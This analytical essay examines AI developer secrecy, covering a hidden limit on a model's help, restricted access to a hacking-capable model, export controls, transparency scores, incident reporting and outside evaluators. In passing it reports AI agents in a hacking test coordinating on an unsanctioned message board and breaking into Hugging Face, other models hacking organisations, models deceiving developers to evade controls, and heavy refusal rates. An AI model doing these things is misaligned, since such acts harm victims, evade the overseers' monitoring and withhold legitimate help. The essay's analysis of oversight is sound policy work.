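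Anthropic lists undermining research at other well-funded AI developers among the ways a misaligned model could do serious harm, though it thinks the overall risk from misaligned behaviour by its models is very low. Under the hidden limit, Anthropic itself deliberately weakened the help that such developers received. If one of them had noticed subtle faults in Fable 5's work, it could have blamed the policy and never reported a real sign of misalignment.

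The methods could also have unwanted effects. Early prototypes of the limit made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and Anthropic recorded signs of apparent distress in the model. The released version did not increase those signs. Users may still build on faulty reasoning they receive, whereas a refusal would let them look for help elsewhere.

Defenders of hidden measures can fairly reply that objecting to all unseen influence would mean objecting to every commercial chatbot. Developers train their models to avoid certain topics and tones, and give them instructions that customers don't see. But most of this shaping applies to everyone who asks the same question, so outsiders can discover it by testing. The original Fable 5 limit, by contrast, was meant to identify people by their apparent purpose and give them a worse answer that looked like an honest attempt. Banks also keep their fraud-detection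 rules secret, but when a bank suspects fraud, it declines the payment rather than sending a smaller amount and letting the customer believe the full sum has arrived.

A developer could also delay the notice instead of omitting it. If Anthropic told affected customers a week later that it had limited some of their answers, someone probing the safeguard would learn much more slowly how it works, and honest researchers could discard the affected work and appeal. Other users would have less reason to worry about every odd reply, since a week without a notice would mean the reply hadn't been limited. But a customer who had used a faulty answer would find out too late, so refusing openly would still be better where a secretly weakened answer could cause real damage.

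## Restricted access to cyber-capable models and the reaction of other governments

In April 2026, two months before the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic announced a more dangerous model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company described how well the model could break into software and withheld it from nearly everyone. Foreign governments and competitors knew that the capability existed and that they couldn't have it. Their reactions therefore help to show whether shutting rivals out provokes them even when the programme isn't secret.

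### The announcement and the contracts

The public first learned of the model by accident on 26 March. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left a draft announcement, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files, in a data store that anyone could search. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it expected later models to exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The company blamed human error and confirmed that a few customers were testing the model. The draft already included a plan to give defenders access first, so Anthropic did not devise the restriction to reassure people after the leak.

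Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven partners that would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. All eleven were American, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, but didn't publish their names. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

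Anthropic withheld the details of unrepaired flaws, but for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description that nobody can use to recover it. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the one Anthropic had in April. A developer can use this method to keep a secret temporarily and still prove later what it knew and when.

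Members of the restricted-access program had signed confidentiality agreements that stopped them from sharing what Claude Mythos found, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic said the partners had asked for this, which is plausible, since few companies want others to know about their unrepaired flaws. But companies often run the same software, so a bank that learned of a weakness might have been unable to warn another bank. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks.

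In May Anthropic began letting members share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* dates this change to the week before Gottheimer's letter, so the letter can't have caused it, though others may have complained earlier.

Anthropic's main argument for the restriction was that defenders needed a head start, but its own figures show how hard it was for them to use one. By 22 May, according to an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had reported what it rated as 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 of the serious flaws, and they had repaired 75. Some maintainers, already overloaded, asked the company to slow down. The number of repairs was bound to rise, since most of the 90 days that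 the software industry normally allows for them remained. Still, there were too few people to check the reports and write repairs, and giving more defenders access to the model would not have solved that immediately.

### Washington and the guest list

The US government soon had a say in who got access to Mythos. Anthropic wanted to raise the number of organisations using the model from about 50 to 120, but in late April the Wall Street Journal, citing an unnamed official, reported that the White House was against this. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* gives two reasons. The administration feared misuse, and it thought Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more customers without slowing the service to federal agencies, including the NSA. The second reason is unrelated to misuse, so some organisations may have had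 to wait to keep the American government's own service fast.

The expansion went ahead on 2 June. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

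Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released that week. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government disclosed little about its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It called the order a misunderstanding. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that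 exploited a flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners protected very little, though Anthropic had an interest in that result. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a report, based on anonymous sources, that officials feared a group linked to China would use the method to reach Mythos. The government has not confirmed this.

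Before the order, the Commerce Department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export. The order relied partly on rules about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

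On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew the whole order. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology rules, classes the measure as an export ban that lasted from 12 to 30 June. In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised the government access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also flags harmless programming requests more often.

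Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### Allies with and without access

Britain was the only country besides the United States to receive Mythos Preview in April. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and published an evaluation confirming that it could carry out complex attacks that no earlier AI model had completed. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was taking steps to protect its critical infrastructure. The governor of the Bank of England warned that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open". Access did not prevent alarm in Britain and may have increased it, because British officials no longer had to rely on Anthropic's claims about what the model could do.

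The alarm was similar in countries without access. The European Central Bank began asking banks about their defences, and Canada's finance minister compared the threat to the closing of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Germany's cybersecurity agency did not get access to the model, but its president, Claudia Plattner, met Anthropic's staff in San Francisco and said she had gained "meaningful insight" into how it worked. She still described a fundamental change in cyber threats. Ministers and central bankers seem to have worried mostly about what the model could do, whether or not their governments could use it.

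The European Commission wanted more than a briefing on Mythos and had met Anthropic at least three times by late April, but the two sides could not agree on how to share the model. In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, access to it. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the two sides were still discussing how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), from the Slovak news site Info.sk, suggested that Anthropic's access could itself be a security risk. Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms inspections applies here in a milder form, since ENISA could not use the model without exposing something to Anthropic.

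The export directive then complicated the talks. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Neither ENISA nor Britain's institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to an unnamed source. By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

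Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an adviser at the Inter-American Development Bank, objected to the way Anthropic chose its partners. He told the New York Times that a company could restrict access by criteria that were "opaque and unappealable". Anthropic had published neither its criteria nor the full list of members. In June, when the US government cut off Anthropic's customers for reasons it would not put in writing, Anthropic made much the same complaint and called for a transparent, fair and clear process. Anthropic and Levy Yeyati could both accept that models must sometimes be restricted, but they objected to having no way to learn the reasons or challenge them. A government or company could explain its decisions and allow appeals without giving anyone the model.

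### Reactions in China and Russia

By late April neither the Chinese nor the Russian government had made a major public statement about Mythos. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China was not familiar with the details and supported a peaceful, secure and open cyberspace. A pro-Kremlin Russian outlet called the model "worse than a nuclear bomb". That comment is about the model's power, and the outlet could have made it even if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone.

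Chinese commentators said more than officials did, and many were less hostile than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates several of their articles. In one, a columnist at the technology outlet GeekPark argued that Anthropic had to publicise the threat so that people would defend themselves, but that releasing the capability could set off a catastrophe. An anonymous Chinese security researcher also thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first. He expected models like Mythos to enable people with little skill to carry out attacks.

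Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, was more cynical. It imagined Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offering protection to companies that shared his values and ranking them partly by how much they paid. It also predicted that if the best models stayed private, weaker laboratories could no longer train on their answers and would find it harder to learn how they worked. On this account, restriction gives rivals a stronger motive to catch up but removes one of the cheapest ways to do so.

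The most detailed complaint came from analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC. They pointed out that Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies use much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing's members could learn of the flaws and repair them quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own. The analysts expected the gap in defensive technology to widen.

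This is partly wrong. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software to its maintainers, and once they publish a fix, users in China can install it like anyone else. But a fix doesn't protect anyone in the months before it is published, and it doesn't help with software that only Chinese companies make and nobody in Glasswing has any reason to check.

A Chinese official would also have had reasons for suspicion that IDC's analysts didn't give. The NSA had access to the model, according to The Next Web's article on Mythos and governments, and could in principle use it to find flaws in foreign systems and exploit them before anyone repaired them, though nobody has shown that it did. The Glasswing announcement also contained the statement that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Software that finds flaws is already hard to classify as defensive,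 and it is harder when its maker presents it as a reason for one side to stay ahead.

It is less clear how much Glasswing changed for China. Anthropic doesn't officially offer any Claude model there, so an ordinary release would also have formally excluded Chinese companies. But many Chinese programmers use Claude Code anyway, and some would surely have found a way to use Mythos. The restriction therefore mattered, but it tightened an existing exclusion that Chinese users had adapted to.

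### Prudence or publicity

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie thought Anthropic was right to give large software vendors early access to Mythos, since they could repair their products before attackers caught up. But they objected that the company had made the choice alone and published too little. It had described spectacular successes without saying how often the model raised false alarms. They also thought 50 companies could not replace the expertise of the wider research community. Mythos would probably do worst on unusual software, such as the code in medical devices or industrial machinery, and an attacker who knew that software well might be able to make up for the model's weaknesses.

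The May update answered part of this. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were serious. In April Anthropic had publicised a sample of 198 reports in which its contractors agreed with the model's severity rating 89 percent of the time. The 89 and 62 percent figures measure slightly different things, but the drop suggests that Schneier and Lie were right to distrust a selection of examples. Anthropic could have published such totals without helping attackers.

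Other critics thought the claims of danger were mostly marketing. Several readers of Schneier's blog said so, and one compared the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 claim that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. According to The Next Web, Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", although he agreed with people who were panicking about the implications. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery.

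Fort's result deserves some weight, but he knew which flaw to look for, which is much easier than searching a whole system for a flaw nobody has noticed. The British evaluation is better evidence because the institute had no product to sell. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. So the capability was probably real, though the publicity may still have been self-interested, since a company raising money can gain from a true warning.

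### OpenAI's wider access

OpenAI gave more people access. By mid-April it had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, and offered it to thousands of vetted defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The Next Web judged the model weaker than Mythos at finding flaws. In May OpenAI added Daybreak, a programme that let anyone ask OpenAI to scan their software by filling in a short form. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted to work with as many companies as possible.

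A scanning service is a sensible compromise, at least for customers willing to show OpenAI their code. They learn about flaws in that code without getting a tool they could use to attack others. OpenAI still has to check that whoever submits code owns it, because a thief could submit stolen code.

OpenAI became more restrictive when its own models improved. In September 2026 Axios reported that the company had classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk and would give only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, though OpenAI said when it announced the model that it planned to widen access and relax the safeguards through Daybreak. The two companies may therefore have differed in April more because Anthropic had the more dangerous model at the time than because they had different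 attitudes to openness.

In August, by contrast, Anthropic widened defenders' access to Mythos 5 through other companies' security products and set up a $35 million fund to give open-source developers free use, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Even an independent researcher with a passport can now apply for the lowest level, which includes Mythos models with tighter safeguards, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle level is for organisations whose main work is authorised attacks, such as testing a client's defences.

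Glasswing's members moved to the highest access level, which is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. It allows at most 25 users in each organisation, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. The published criteria address much of Yeyati's complaint, and unsuccessful applicants may reapply after a week. But a foreign power company that needs the highest level still depends on the US government's opinion of it, which is probably what worries other governments most.

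### Looking for escalation

If the restriction had provoked an arms race, at least one rival should have spent more, shortened its tests or hurried a release because of it. No company or official is known to have given the restriction as the reason for doing any of these. A supporter of the claim could still fairly cite four developments, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber within ten days of Glasswing. It could hardly have built the model in that time, but it could have brought the announcement forward. The Next Web interpreted the move as a chance for OpenAI to offer the Trump administration a more attractive alternative, which is plausible but is not OpenAI's own account. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI and the French company Mistral also offered their models to organisations that lacked Mythos, such as European banks. By refusing customers, Anthropic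 seems to have left a market for its competitors, so that powerful security tools reached more people sooner than they otherwise might have. Nothing suggests that either competitor tested its models less carefully as a result.

In Europe, the lack of access led to calls for the continent to build its own model, according to Info.sk, though calling for a model is a much smaller step than funding one. Greater openness would not have prevented these calls, because Europeans knew about Mythos and wanted a tool that no American company or government could switch off. The export directive in June showed that their fear of losing access was reasonable.

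Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called Mythos China's "second wake-up call after ChatGPT". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, said that some Chinese researchers had privately worried about falling further behind. These remarks are the closest things to evidence of escalation by a rival state, but they are American experts' descriptions of a mood two weeks after the announcement. A Chinese budget or plan that mentioned Mythos would be much better evidence. Sheehan's comparison also weakens the case against restricting access, because OpenAI had offered ChatGPT to the public. If a public product was the first wake-up call, Mythos's capability was probably enough to cause the second, even without the restrictions.

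The clearest change of policy was in the United States. *The Mythos Breakthrough*, from the think tank American Action Forum, describes how an administration that had favoured light regulation began to consider safety reviews and earlier government access to new models. An executive order on 2 June set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government before models are released. The United States already had the model, and its response was the opposite of cutting safety to win a race.

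Some of the complaints were about secrecy and others were about exclusion. Gottheimer, Schneier and Lie wanted information, and Anthropic gave them some of it within about six weeks without giving up much. The European Commission already had plenty of information and had held several meetings, but it wanted access to the model, and its complaint lasted five months. The transparency that some critics recommend for calming rivals can therefore remove most of the resentment caused by secrecy, but it probably won't remove the resentment caused by exclusion.

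Anthropic could instead have used the model secretly and reported the flaws one at a time. Chinese analysts would then have had no announcement to worry about, and Europeans would not have asked for access. But a sudden flood of repairs would have been hard to explain, and the leak in March suggests that the secret might not have lasted. Software companies would also have had less warning to prepare for similar models from other developers. The announcement probably caused more alarm in the short run than silence would have, but much of that alarm was useful because it led banks and governments to examine their defences.

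Relations between the United States and China did not break down over Mythos. After a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that Washington had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue between the two countries. The restriction on Mythos can't be credited for the talks, because events that summer had given both governments more urgent things to discuss: OpenAI's agents had broken into the research platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. But Beijing agreed to the talks five months after Anthropic had left Chinese companies out of Glasswing, so the exclusion had not made it unwilling to negotiate.

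## What AI developers disclose, and what secrecy does to cooperation between them

Anthropic published a lot about Mythos for a model that few people could use. Developers usually disclose much less about the models they sell to the public, especially about how they built them and how well the safeguards work.

University researchers have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023 to measure what developers disclose about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, giving a point for each one on which a company had disclosed enough. Of these questions, 34 concern ingredients such as training data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. The researchers asked the companies to send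 reports, and gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

The average score was about 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

Part of the 17-point fall since 2024 comes from changes in how transparency was measured. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated its questions, applied stricter standards to several, and added four companies, two of which came last. But a harder test doesn't easily explain why scores fell so unevenly among companies scored in both years. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic lost 5 and Amazon 2. Some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. The decline was probably real, though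 smaller than 17 points.

The index penalizes a company as much for hiding its water use as for hiding how it protects a model from theft, so its scores don't measure secrecy about safety in particular. On safety, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish the results of risk tests but seldom enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A company could publish the amount of overlap without revealing the questions, so the need to keep tests secret is a poor reason to withhold it.

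Wan and colleagues infer from the wide spread in companies' scores that openness depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, not on industry-wide pressure. This is some evidence against the view that competition forces every developer into secrecy. But the three most open companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses and aren't among the leaders in building the most capable models, so they have less to lose by disclosing information.

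Chinese developers publish less about safety than the leading American developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine large Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to Прайм's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian agency's account of a Reuters story. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine of those had one by the day of release. None of the companies had released a frontier model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. Chinese rules mainly regulate applications and their effects on users, so the companies may be publishing only what the law requires. Outsiders can test many Chinese models themselves because anyone can download them, but this is a poor substitute for knowing what the developer found before release.

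### Delayed papers, a quiet company and a shelved detector

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors had to convince several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company had stopped a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than competing models, and another about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person familiar with the matter denied that Google DeepMind blocked papers on security weaknesses, and said its policy was to give the affected company time to fix them before publication.

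If the researchers were right about the ChatGPT paper, the public missed a warning about a product that millions of people used, but Google DeepMind could have warned OpenAI privately. The reported motive was to avoid a quarrel, so the secrecy could even have protected relations between the two competitors.

Safe Superintelligence publishes hardly anything. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 to build a single product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and in April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion. In November 2025 Sutskever declined to explain one of his technical ideas to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that not everyone in the field could discuss such things freely any more. But he said he now saw more value in showing powerful AI to the public gradually, and he expected fierce competitors to start working together on safety as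 AI grew more powerful. Competitors deciding how to respond to his company would have had little to go on except its funding and his reputation.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had for about a year held back a finished safeguard, a tool for recognising ChatGPT's writing. When the chatbot has several suitable words to choose from, the tool steers its choices into a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. According to OpenAI's internal documents, the tool was 99.9 percent accurate on long enough passages. The idea was already public, because the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had described his work on it for OpenAI in 2022.

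OpenAI said that people could defeat the tool by having another model reword the text, and that it might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. But the Journal also reported a survey in which nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked its text and a competitor didn't. That problem comes more from competition than from secrecy, and it disappears if all developers mark their text. Google published the code for its own text watermark in October 2024. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic text so that machines can detect it, as far as technically feasible.

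### What the law requires, and what companies may leave out

Governments have begun to require disclosure on safety as well. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California set up a system for reporting harmful incidents and protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators. Three months later the state passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

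California's law lets a developer remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, along with anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years. The removed information is therefore a shallow secret, meaning that readers know something is missing. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely.

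OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. They give the European Commission's AI Office full reports on their most capable models, but need to publish only summaries, and only where these help others assess or reduce the risks. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken a safeguard.

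All three systems set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to officials. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York will allow 72 hours. The European code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. None of these rules requires a developer to warn its competitors, who may be about to make the same mistake.

### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

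On 11 July 2026 OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test and supposedly isolated them from one another. According to METR's report in August, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

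For four days, Hugging Face was publicly dealing with an intruder that OpenAI hadn't recognised as its own model. The delay harmed Hugging Face, but it came from poor monitoring rather than secrecy, because OpenAI could not disclose what it didn't know. The European code would not have sped up the warning, because it gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. California's law might not have applied, since most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or enormous damage. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls.

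OpenAI and the outside investigators published full reports on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents. Other developers run similar tests, so they had good reason to want the details sooner. The early news was enough to prompt some of them to check their own records, or at least to report incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described "a wave of admissions" set off by the news about Hugging Face, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

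Whether this is a clear case of secrecy doing harm depends on when Anthropic noticed its incidents. If it noticed in April and had warned other developers then, OpenAI could have checked its own test environment before July. The Australian case is similar. An organisation that learns late of a break-in can still close the hole, but by then it may have deleted the records that would show what the intruder saw. The usual reason for delaying news of a software flaw doesn't apply after a break-in, because the victim is the one who needs protection. A developer should therefore tell the victim at once, even if it waits a little before telling everyone else.

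In September Dean Ball, who now headed strategic futures at OpenAI, said that the company had no formal policy on publicly reporting serious incidents. "And we're not alone in this," he told Axios (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Ball had attacked Anthropic's hidden limit in June. In November California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face incident was just one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Bonta is making a case against the company, and his count depends on what he includes. But if it is roughly right, neither the public nor other developers had heard of most of these incidents.

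### Cooperation between competitors

Competing developers had already worked together on safety before these incidents. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models, after each had relaxed some safeguards for the other. Anthropic said in its report, which VentureBeat covered, that this was useful because no single team can explore all the ways to design long simulated scenarios. Reasoning models generally resisted attempts to get round their safeguards. In a test of factual accuracy, Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

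The two companies tested only models that customers could already use. Neither showed the other an unreleased system or its training data, so they could run the exercise without giving up any important secret. It also survived a commercial dispute. Wired reported at the start of that month that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service, but had promised to keep access open for safety testing.

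In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their safeguards, threats such as misuse by criminals, and worrying new capabilities. The members exchange this information privately. This makes sense, since a company would be unlikely to report a way around its own safeguards if the report were public, but it also means that outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

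Antitrust law is another obstacle. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and companies that exchange information about future products can appear to be making such an agreement. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. A warning about a new way round AI safeguards seems similar enough to be fairly safe. An agreement to release models more slowly is much riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. In December 2024 the same agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance on what is allowed.

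Secrecy has hindered cooperation in some documented cases. For example, Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms at first kept members from warning others about flaws. The broader claim that secrecy makes developers less willing to cooperate is an inference, and the timing of events doesn't support it very well. In 2025, when the transparency scores fell, the Forum's members agreed to share information and the two leading rivals tested each other's models. Public openness and private cooperation therefore seem at least partly independent. The companies might still have done more together if they had known more about one another, but nobody can observe projects that were never proposed.

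Sharing between rival states is harder, because each may use what it learns against the other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers the risks that joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by tampering with shared software. The paper compares four areas of research and concludes that two may be suitable for cooperation. These are verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for testing and managing AI. Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities are riskier to share, because they involve sensitive information that could leak to the other side.

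This answer is more useful than general advice to share or to keep quiet, and it fits the racing models, in which a method that makes a rival safer without making it faster is usually worth sharing. It also bears on a common argument for racing, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made when he said, according to Axios, that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Better verification would let each government check whether the other had paused, though Bessent may have doubted China's intentions more than his ability to observe them.

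### Embedded evaluators

Developers can also share information with outside evaluators without publishing it. Until recently, these evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their makers, also notes that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An evaluator can check those procedures only from inside the company. Apollo stood to gain from embedded evaluation work, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

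On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that included outside assessment. Carrying out these commitments soon proved difficult, because the evidence that evaluators need is often also a trade secret. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an October Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI had also published seven principles for assessors, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they included time to fix problems before publication.

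Anthropic brought in six METR employees on 15 October and gave them company computers and office space. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing what they hide. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors, on terms that differ a good deal.

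| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; some redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
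| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

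Critics said that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

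Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's objection. The article also noted that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site. They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered these much less reliable than human researchers.

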